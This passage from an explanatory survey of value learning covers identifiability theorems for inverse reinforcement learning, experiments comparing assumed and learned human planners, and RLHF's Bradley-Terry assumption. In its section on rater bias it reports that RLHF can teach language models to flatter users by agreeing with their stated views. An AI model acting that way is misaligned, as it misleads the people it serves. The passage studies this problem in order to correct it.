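Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the three bad ones, in which case a preference for simplicity would count against it. They reason that the true pair has to record how far each bias distorts each choice. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account would have to split each price into the part that reflected what the person wanted and the part the digits added. The conjecture is plausible, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on it, because simplicity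 can't be used to separate the good and bad pairs if they are about equally simple.

In the theorem, "about equally" allows differences of a few bits, because program length depends on the programming language. Under the usual conversion from length to probability, each extra bit halves a pair's probability, so a pair that is ten bits longer is about a thousand times less likely. Nothing guarantees that the few bits of difference favour the true pair. For example, a program that seeks the highest number is no longer than one that seeks the lowest.

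Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Penalizing slow programs doesn't remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex doesn't remove it either, because one bad pair can be used in some situations and another in the rest.

The theorem also suggests a difficulty with networks that learn to predict people. The shortest program for someone's behaviour might well contain their real goals and a way of pursuing them. The "no reward" pair would then contain those goals too, but as part of a habit. Similarly, a network could represent a person's goals accurately, but we could not tell from its predictions which part represents them.

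### What varied situations can settle

The positive results all assume something about the planner. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the agent always acts optimally. In one of their examples, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or it may also get a smaller reward from square y on the way. The experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y instead when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, then y must be worth something, and the experimenter can estimate roughly how much from the distances.

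An experimenter who can rearrange the environment freely needs few experiments to work out how an agent values each square. Each experiment can offer choices between many pairs of squares at once, which halves the number of candidates for the best square. The same method finds the worst square. For every other square, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. Adjusting the odds shows where the square's value lies between the two. For 100 squares and a precision of one part in a thousand, this takes about 24 experiments, with 7 to find the best square, 7 to find the worst and 10 to place the rest. By contrast, in Amin and Singh's simulations with rewards of up to 10, the best estimate from a single maze had an error of more than 5.

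But these 24 experiments would run just as smoothly with an anti-rational agent, and the experimenter would infer the reverse of its true rewards. They also can't rule out that the agent values all squares equally and moves arbitrarily.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the agent acts with a known degree of randomness rather than perfectly optimally. Observing the agent in one environment still isn't enough to recover its rewards. With 100 squares and 4 moves from each, there are 400 rewards to find. The frequencies of the four moves from each square must add up to 1, so each square gives only three independent numbers, or 300 in all. The missing 100 numbers are the long-run values of being in each square. Without these, an observer can't tell whether someone goes into the kitchen because they like the kitchen or because of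 what they can do next.

Observing the agent in a second environment can separate these explanations, as can observing a second agent with the same rewards but a different discount rate (how quickly future rewards lose weight). Cao and colleagues prove that if the two environments or discount rates differ enough, the observations determine the rewards except for a constant that doesn't affect behaviour.

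Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly what remains ambiguous in one environment, even with unlimited data from a Boltzmann agent. Two kinds of change to the reward are undetectable:

- **Potential shaping** adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back when the agent leaves.
- **Redistribution** moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same.

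For example, suppose a bus is equally likely to be early or late. A passenger who values early arrival at 10 and late arrival at 0 will take it as often as one who values early arrival at 0 and late arrival at 10, because the ride is worth 5 on average to both. But in a town where the bus is always late, the ride is worth 0 to the first passenger and 10 to the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a new environment works differently in enough places, the learned reward can be almost arbitrary there. This strong result requires rewards that depend on the outcome as well as the action. The ambiguity from shaping is more general, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that it remains in current methods "regardless of how rich the data is".

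### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

No simple planner describes people exactly. According to Skalse and Abate's 2022 results, how much this matters depends on what the learner needs to find out. A learner that uses the Boltzmann rule can find the best course of action as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation. It can rank all courses of action correctly if it is wrong about beta, but not if it is wrong about anything else. A learner that assumes perfect optimality cannot tolerate any error in that assumption.

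Inverse reinforcement learning is particularly sensitive to errors in the assumed discount rate. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank everything identically. They prove that if the assumed discount rate is wrong by any amount, the error cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5. At that distance, the inferred reward has little to do with the true one. The same holds for errors about how the environment works.

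Potential shaping shows how such a tiny mistake can matter. Suppose a learner assumes that people multiply rewards by 0.9 for each step of delay. It can't detect a bonus of 9,000 for entering the kitchen combined with a penalty of 10,000 for leaving one step later, because the delayed penalty counts as 9,000 and cancels the bonus. If the true factor is 0.901, the penalty counts as 9,010. Each visit to the kitchen then appears to lose the person 10 points, far more than the 2.20 gained by having tea instead of coffee. An assistant that used this reward with the correct factor would keep the person out of the kitchen.

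This is a worst case that includes rewards no sensible designer would consider, such as thousands of points for standing in a kitchen. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the learner to a narrower set of rewards might avoid some of these failures, as long as the true reward is in the set. The theorems also don't rule out practical success. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. Drivers mostly want to reach their destination, so rationality is a safer assumption for route choice than for smoking or saving money.

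In a longer treatment, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that nobody will realistically remove every error from a model of human behaviour. Recent work tries to make the assumed planners more lifelike:

- Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study people who are still learning what works. They assume that the person improves over time in one of two specified ways, and they prove guarantees for some settings and impossibility for others.
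- *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) covers people who make the best use of limited attention. Its method recovers a range of possible preferences and attention costs, not a single answer.
- *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that in games with several rounds, a move's value depends on what the player expects the partner to do. A generous offer might therefore come from kindness or from a plan to earn more later.

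These planners are more realistic than a perfect optimizer, but each one is still an assumption about how preferences lead to choices.

### What this means for the two views

These results rule out a strong version of the scaling view, which holds that a system could learn people's values just by watching enough behaviour. More data can improve the system's predictions, but it can't identify people's values, because every compatible pair of values and decision procedure makes the same predictions.

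The formal results also show a limit of BIB and AGENT, which score only predictions. A model that assumed every agent was anti-rational and had reversed goals could get the same score as HBToM. HBToM avoids this interpretation because its designers allowed only positive values of beta. Infant looking times have the same limit, since they measure what a baby expects an agent to do, not what the baby thinks the agent wants.

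The rational-agent prior lets a learner infer preferences from behaviour, which behavioural data alone can't do, and this supports the core-knowledge view. But other assumptions could also make the inference possible. Suppose a learner doesn't assume that people are rational and assumes only one thing about their rewards, that they dislike being burned. When it sees them avoid hot stoves, it can conclude that they generally act for their preferences rather than against them. If they choose drinks in the same way, it can infer that someone who chooses tea prefers it.

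Armstrong and Mindermann also conclude that people must share assumptions "that are not learned from observations", since people often agree about each other's motives. The theorem covers only observers who have nothing except behaviour to go on, so it does not show that these assumptions are innate. A child also has wants of its own and can notice that it usually reaches for what it wants. It could then assume that other people are similar, much as Woodward's account suggests. That is still an assumption, but a different one from the principle of efficient action.

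Nor does the theorem require engineers to write the assumption by hand, since training examples and labels can supply it too.

### People also say what they want

A supporter of the scaling view can reply that people also say what they value. The tea drinker can say "I prefer tea". Language models are trained on vast numbers of such remarks, along with apologies, regrets and complaints about bad habits.

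Formally, though, speech is behaviour too, and so part of the policy. Someone who acts against all their preferences would also misreport them. To learn anything from what people say, an observer has to assume something about how speech depends on preferences. Suppose the observer starts with even odds that a person either likes tea, or likes coffee but chooses badly, and then hears the person say "I prefer tea".

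| Assumption about speech | Chance of saying this if the person likes tea | Chance if the person likes coffee | Belief in tea afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usually true | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Unrelated to preferences | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Usually false | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The rejoinder is therefore correct that taking speech as evidence requires an assumption, but this assumption is much easier to supply than a model of human planning. When a language model outputs "she prefers tea", readers supply it by taking "prefers" in the ordinary sense. When developers train an assistant to bring people what they ask for, they build the assumption into the training. Nobody has to write a planner in either case, so with human testimony, much of the scaling view still holds in practice.

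Even sincere people can be wrong about themselves, which is a harder problem. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that changing the order of survey questions changes what people report about their own values, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. Suppose a smoker says "I want to quit" but smokes nine evenings in ten. An observer who trusts choices concludes that the smoker wants to smoke, while one who trusts words concludes that these are lapses. Most people would probably trust the smoker's words, but they might trust the choices of someone who claims to love opera and never goes. A value learner needs some way to tell these cases apart, and hearing the same statements more often won't provide it.

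Asking people to compare two options avoids some of the vagueness of ordinary speech, but it requires assumptions about their mistakes. A judge who prefers tea to coffee and never errs picks tea every time, whether the difference in value is 1 or 100. If the judge instead errs according to the Boltzmann rule, they pick tea more often when the difference is larger, so we can infer the size of the difference from how often they choose tea. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons can therefore be more informative than perfect ones. This inference works only if the errors follow the assumed rule.

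An observer could also look at how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and have calculated that Bob's cards are probably worse. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the winning hand. If Alice were a computer program, the observer could read her code to see which calculation led to the call. But the observer would have to know what each variable stands for, and a human brain has no labelled variables.

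*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes a more practical source of evidence, which is records of what people do in tasks where the reward is already known or someone can label it. A system can learn from these records how people's behaviour relates to their rewards and apply this to new cases. To infer what the tea drinker values, it would still have to assume that people choose drinks in much the same way as they act in the recorded tasks.

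## Reward-learning experiments: assuming rationality against learning how people choose

A value learner with a built-in rational-agent prior should be able to infer what someone wants from a few choices, because the prior already connects choices to wishes. But it would probably also treat mistakes as evidence of what the person wants. If someone plans badly and misses a deadline, it may conclude that they never cared about the deadline. A learner that builds its model of people from data should learn to predict such mistakes, but it would probably need far more examples and be less reliable in unfamiliar situations. It might also predict people's choices very well without separating what they want from how they choose.

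Most tests of these predictions use simulated people because, as Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality*, nobody has access to a real person's reward function to check the learner's answer against. With a simulated person, the experimenter writes the reward function and sees whether the learner recovers it.

### Writing known biases into the planner

A hand-built planner doesn't have to be rational. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built one for agents that have false beliefs or give in to temptation. They modeled temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward's value by 1 + k × delay. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but choose the $100 when day 30 arrives.

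In an example with made-up numbers, k is 1, a donut is worth 10 to Alice, and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 15. From her home, the donut shop is 4 steps away and the café is 6. The donut therefore counts as 10/5 = 2.0 and the meal as 15/7 = 2.1, so she sets off for the café. When she reaches the donut shop on the way, the donut counts as 10 and the meal, still two steps away, counts as 15/3 = 5, so she goes in. An agent with more foresight would take a longer route to avoid the shop.

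Evans and colleagues gave their learner a range of possible agents and used Bayes's rule to infer which fitted the observed actions. In one test, an agent ate donuts twice and went to the café once, by the long route. A learner that allows only random errors infers that the agent prefers donuts and that the café trip was a mistake. Their learner assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café, because a detour around a donut shop looks like an attempt to resist the donuts.

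The same researchers asked 50 people, and 54% chose the café. They report this as agreement with the model, with a 95% margin of error of 7 points. The usual margin for a yes-or-no question with 50 respondents is 14 points, so the result is indistinguishable from an even split. The result still suggests that many people don't simply count choices, since the agent had chosen donuts twice as often as the café. In another experiment, people who knew nothing about the agent's past explained its route by false beliefs or ordinary preferences more often than by temptation, and the model also ranked those explanations higher.

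This approach keeps the main advantage of a built-in planner, since it can learn something from only three short walks. It also avoids mistaking temptation for preference. HBToM's efficiency parameter could not do this because it allows only for random errors. But the approach works only for biases that its designers thought of.

### Learning the planner from examples

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner instead. They used a neural network whose layers imitate a standard planning algorithm, which gave it some planning structure from the start, but it had to learn the details from simulated agents moving around 8,000 small grids.

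Behaviour alone can't separate a planner from a reward, so the researchers had to add assumptions. They assumed that an agent plans in the same way on every grid, and combined this with one of two others:

- **Some rewards are known.** The network learns how the agent plans from 7,000 grids with known rewards. It then infers the rewards in the other 1,000.
- **The agent is close to rational.** The network first learns to imitate perfect planners on 7,000 simulated grids. It then adjusts its planner and its estimates of the rewards together until they fit the agent's behaviour.

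The agents were a perfect planner and five biased ones, each with and without random errors. To score an inferred reward function, the researchers had a perfect planner optimize for it and measured how much of the available true reward the planner collected. The methods in the first four rows of the table use the same kind of network but differ in the source of the network's model of the agent. The method in the last row replaces the network with an exact planning algorithm that assumes the agent is rational.

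| Source of the planner | Agents without random errors | Agents with random errors | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network, assumes perfect rationality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network, assumes the Boltzmann rule | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network, learns from known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network, learns from a rational start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact rational planner | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

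Learning the planner gained about 10 points over the Boltzmann assumption when some rewards were known, and about 7 points when the planner started from an assumption of rationality. Shah and colleagues consider these gains small compared with the loss from using a network instead of an exact planner. When the agent was perfectly rational, the exact planner collected 98.1% of the reward and the learned planners collected about 87%.

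The full results are less favourable to the exact planner. It did best with every agent that made no random errors, including the biased ones, but it collected only about half the reward with agents that made random errors. With an agent that was rational apart from such errors, it collected 9%. The researchers don't report results for an exact planner with a suitable beta, which would have been the fairest comparison with the learned planners.

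They also tried leaving out the rational start, so the network had to learn the planner and the rewards together from scratch. The next table gives the results for the perfectly rational agent. Its last column shows how well each method predicted the agent's moves after the walls changed but the rewards stayed the same.

| Method | True reward collected | Moves predicted correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
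| Exact rational planner | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Learned planner, rational start | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned planner, no rational start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

Ranking the predictors by accuracy exactly reverses their ranking by how much they had learned about what the agent wanted. The best predictor had learned almost nothing, and the worst had learned nearly everything that mattered. The prediction scores are rough, because several moves are often equally good and a sound planner may pick a different one from the agent. Even so, the results clearly show that predictive accuracy is not a reliable test of whether a value learner has found the right values.

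These networks are small and old, and a modern one would presumably lose less by approximating a planner. It would still need the extra assumptions, but the experiment shows that training examples can supply them. Training on examples with known rewards worked slightly better than starting from a rational-agent model, so the rational-agent prior was not the only way to make learning possible.

### The cost of a wrong model

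Chan and colleagues measured how much worse a learner does when its model of the person is wrong. They simulated eight departures from perfect rationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control over chance events. Assuming the Boltzmann rule for someone with a different bias could be worse than keeping the initial guess. A learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better.

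They also found, to their surprise, that irrational people's preferences can be easier to infer than rational people's. For seven of the eight departures from rationality, at least one strength of the departure made the reward easier to infer, provided that the learner had the correct model. In their driving example, a car merges into traffic and the learner has to infer which of four sets of preferences the driver has. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the same two cars whatever the preferences are, so the learner's typical probability for the right set stays at 25%. A driver who plans only three steps ahead leaves the road to overtake if speed matters enough, and merges otherwise. Watching this driver raises the probability to about 50%.

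A person's mistakes can be evidence about what they want, much as the inconsistency of someone's choices between two drinks can show how strongly they prefer one. To use this evidence, the learner needs a precise model of the mistakes, and nobody has one for real people.

If every available model of people is somewhat wrong, it matters how quickly errors in the model increase the error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves a pessimistic result and an optimistic one. The pessimistic result is that a person's behaviour can differ arbitrarily little from the learner's model and still produce a huge error in the inferred reward. The proof relies on a contrived person who behaves oddly at exactly the actions in the data. In one example, a certain reward makes the person a billion times more likely to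 choose almost exactly the observed action.

The optimistic result excludes such people. Roughly, it requires that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better never causes them to switch. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the human model

The error in the human model is the average divergence between the predicted and actual choice probabilities across the situations the person encounters. The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. Halving the error in the model halves the upper bound on the error in the reward.

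This result is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem that even a tiny mistake about the discount rate can ruin the inferred reward, because Hong and colleagues assume that the data would identify a single reward if the human model were correct. That assumption rules out the undetectable bonuses and penalties behind the theorem. The learner in Hong and colleagues' experiments also had to find only one number, such as the position of a landing pad. Human values have many more parts, so the optimistic result is a weaker guarantee for a value learner than it sounds.

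Their test with real people used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The ten players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate them, then moved the learner's model step by step from a near-perfect pilot towards that network. The learner's estimate of the pad's position steadily improved. This is encouraging, though at the last step the learner's model is an exact copy of the players whose goal it is used to infer.

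### Working alongside a person

Unlike these experiments, *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) varied how much behaviour each kind of learner saw. In a driving simulator, a robot car had to change lanes to avoid two trucks, and it did best by merging ahead of a car whose simulated human driver would slow down to make room. One version of the robot assumed that the driver was maximizing a reward and learned how much the driver cared about things like speed and collisions. The other used an ordinary neural network to predict the driver's actions.

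Both robots started with recordings of the driver alone on the road. The planner-based robot could already merge ahead, because it assumed that a driver who dislikes collisions will brake. The network's recordings didn't show the driver reacting to other cars, so its robot waited for the driver to pass. Collecting more data by driving did not help, because the robot never tried to merge ahead and so never recorded the driver giving way. It caught up only when given examples of the best manoeuvre, and then it needed about ten times as much data as the planner-based robot.

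In that test the simulated driver fitted the planner's assumptions exactly. Swamy and colleagues then changed the driver in eight ways, such as adding blind spots, panic or a wish to stay in front of robots. The planner-based robot usually still earned as much reward or more, and it did better when it met a changed driver without retraining. Part of this was luck. The robot planned only a few steps ahead, and its mistaken prediction that the aggressive driver would slow down led it to attempt a merge that earned reward later. The researchers expect a network with enough suitable data to do better in general. Their results support the prediction about data fairly well and the one about transfer more weakly.

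*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested learned human models with real people. The experiments used a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for serving soup. Some agents learned by playing with copies of themselves or with other agents, so they came to expect a partner who played as they did. Another learned by playing with a network trained to imitate people from only about eight recorded games for each kitchen.

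Sixty people then each played with one of the agents in five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the best of the others in the remaining two. Agents trained with copies of themselves kept colliding with people who went around the kitchen the other way, or waited by one pot while the person filled another. In the two kitchens without a clear advantage, one problem was that the imitation network was a poor model of people.

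So even with little data, a rough learned model can be much more useful than assuming an ideal partner. But the partners' goal was known in advance, since everyone was trying to serve soup. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example where the partner's preferences are not known. A person dislikes onions and tries to make tomato soup, but an agent trained with a variety of skilled artificial partners adds onions anyway, which makes the soup worthless. The paper proposes training agents with partners that have many different preferences, including ones that lead to low scores in the game.

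### The Boltzmann rule inside a data-driven method

Developers of language models combine the two approaches. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a network called a reward model learns to score answers consistently with their choices. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

To turn choices into scores, the reward model needs a rule that connects them. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry formula, which is the Boltzmann rule for two options. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the Boltzmann rule gives

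P(A) = exp(beta × r(A)) / [exp(beta × r(A)) + exp(beta × r(B))]

= 1 / [1 + exp(−beta × (r(A) − r(B)))]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(beta × r(A)) gives the second line. When beta = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. An answer that scores 2 points more than the other is chosen 88% of the time, just as the dot took a route that was 2 steps shorter 88% of the time.

The method therefore assumes some rationality, although it learns nearly everything else from data. This assumption is much weaker than the one in HBToM. It includes nothing about goals, routes or effort, and requires only that raters choose the better answer more often than the worse one, and more reliably when the difference is large. But data can't replace the assumption, because a high score means "better" only if beta is positive.

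Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that the same rule can cover many other kinds of evidence:

P(c) = exp(beta × r(ψ(c))) / the sum of exp(beta × r(ψ(c′))) over all options c′

Here c is what the person did, the options are what they could have done instead, and ψ translates each option into something the robot does. When a rater compares two answers, the options are the answers and ψ changes nothing. When someone switches off a robot, the options are to press the button or leave it alone. ψ translates pressing it into the robot stopping and leaving it alone into the robot carrying on, so the robot can infer that stopping was better. A tidy row of shoes by the door is also evidence of what people want, since someone made the effort to arrange them.

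The designer has to guess which options the person was choosing from, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead the robot to learn the wrong rewards. For example, if nobody was in the room to press the stop button, the robot should not conclude that people wanted it to continue.

### Raters who make the same mistake

Random errors by raters tend to cancel out as comparisons accumulate, but shared biases don't. Suppose three in four raters prefer a flattering answer to a more accurate one. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the flattering answer a lead of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 points, and another million comparisons would only make that figure more precise. This is the predicted failure of a rational-agent prior on a large scale, because the method treats a mistake that many raters share as what they want.

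*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses one such case. If raters tend to favour answers that agree with the user's stated view, the reward model can learn that agreement is good in itself. This can happen even when the data include users on both sides of an issue, because the raters favour agreement with whichever side the user takes. The paper conjectures that the problem is worse when people rate answers to their own questions.

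*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct such biases by giving each comparison its own beta. A language model estimates how likely the rater's choice is to reflect a known bias. A high estimate lowers the comparison's beta, which reduces its influence on the scores. If three biased comparisons each have a beta of 0.1 and one sound comparison has a beta of 0.9, the sound one outweighs the other three combined by 0.9 to 0.3.

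They tested this on questions designed to trigger 29 biases. Each question had a sound answer and a biased one. They simulated the raters' choices, and the table shows how often the trained language model gave the sound answer. Before this training, it did so 42.4% of the time.

| Biased choices for each sound choice | Fixed beta of 1 | Beta set for each comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
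| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When biased choices outnumbered sound ones by three to one, lower fixed values of beta did no better than 1. This is as expected, because changing beta everywhere only rescales the scores. The improvement came from knowing which choices to distrust, and it depended heavily on how well the judge identified each bias. For the 21 biases that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, the language model improved by over 80 points compared with a fixed beta. For the four biases on which the judge did little better than guessing, it improved by at most one point.

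The knowledge about human error comes from a pretrained language model, as the scaling view would predict, but the Boltzmann rule still connects choices to values. The researchers also helped a little. They used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge, and tuned the method on questions with known answers. Real values don't come with known answers, since a person who stays in a dull job may have fallen for a bias or may simply like security. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism when a language model overrules what people say they prefer.

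### Raters who want different things

The Bradley-Terry formula also assumes that one set of scores can explain everyone's choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists ways this assumption can fail. A person may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because a different quality stands out in each comparison. No scores can reproduce such a cycle, and if all three preferences are equally strong, the best fit gives A, B and C the same score.

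When raters have different preferences, developers can't learn what each group wants from comparisons of two answers, however many they collect. They need rankings of three or more. *PEBS* (2026) raises a related problem, that pooling everyone's comparisons fits an average rater who may not resemble any actual one. It instead uses a long-established statistical compromise, estimating how each rater uses the scale and pulling that estimate towards the group average, most strongly for raters with few comparisons. A value learner could likewise use data about everyone to fill gaps in its data about one person.

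### Learned models of human choice

If errors are the main weakness of the Boltzmann rule, an obvious alternative is to replace it with a model trained on what people choose. Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021) did this for choices between gambles, with the unconstrained network that eventually beat every existing theory. They also tested networks that kept the form of a theory and learned its parts. In expected utility theory, as Ho and Griffiths describe the method, the probability of choosing a gamble is proportional to

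exp(the sum of p × u(x) over the possible outcomes)

where p is the probability of an outcome and u(x) is how much the person values the amount x. A network learned the shape of u from the data. Another version let a second network learn how people distort the probabilities. These models are convenient for a value learner because u is a separate part that an engineer can inspect. The unconstrained network only outputs a choice.

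A designer can also put psychological theory into the training data. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin and colleagues (2019) trained networks first on artificial choices generated by psychological models and then on real human choices. They argue that human choices are so noisy that a general-purpose network needs either enormous samples or a suitable inductive bias, and they collected over 240,000 judgements to study when the bias helps. As with the rational start in the grid experiments, the network learned its prior from examples and could later depart from it.

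Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a learned model of this kind, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They further trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on written records of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from the instructions and the participant's earlier choices, and it generally did so better than models psychologists had designed for the particular tasks.

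Critics accept that Centaur predicts well but doubt that it explains anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and could probably fit any data with regular patterns, human or not. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) disputes that such models are general across domains.

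*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines a game in which the player's first choice usually leads to a particular second stage, which may offer a reward. Some people use these odds to plan ahead, others repeat whatever was last rewarded, and many mix the two. Centaur produces a similar mixture when it plays on its own. When predicting real players, it gave their actual choices a typical probability of about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. But it has no explicit mechanism for working out where a first choice will lead.

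That may not matter to an engineer who only wants predictions. It matters more for a value learner, because a player who repeats a bad choice out of habit still wants to win, and Centaur can predict the habit without representing that goal. In many of these experiments, though, the instructions tell people to earn points, so Centaur has had something like the known rewards in Shah and colleagues' experiment. An engineer could describe the same task with different payoffs and see which ones make a person's choices most likely under Centaur. This would be inverse planning with a learned planner. It would work only if Centaur's predictions changed correctly with the payoffs, both in laboratory games and in everyday settings such as kitchens and offices.

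### Language models as a source of priors about wishes

A learned prior can also cover what people want. *From Weights to Words* (2026) addresses the problem that two options can differ in thousands of ways at once, so a single choice hardly narrows down the reason for it. Someone who picks one hotel over another may care about the price, the view or the distance to the station, but probably not about its shorter name. Language models have learned which reasons are plausible. When the researchers asked them to explain a choice in words, the models reliably gave sensible explanations suited to the kind of choice.

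Gelpí and colleagues had used language models in a similar way, to propose preferences that a program then tested against an agent's actions. *From Weights to Words* also labels each inferred preference in ordinary language. The label may state a plausible reason that isn't the real one, but a person can read it and correct it. For example, if the system infers "prefers cheap hotels", the user can reply that their employer was paying and had set a limit.
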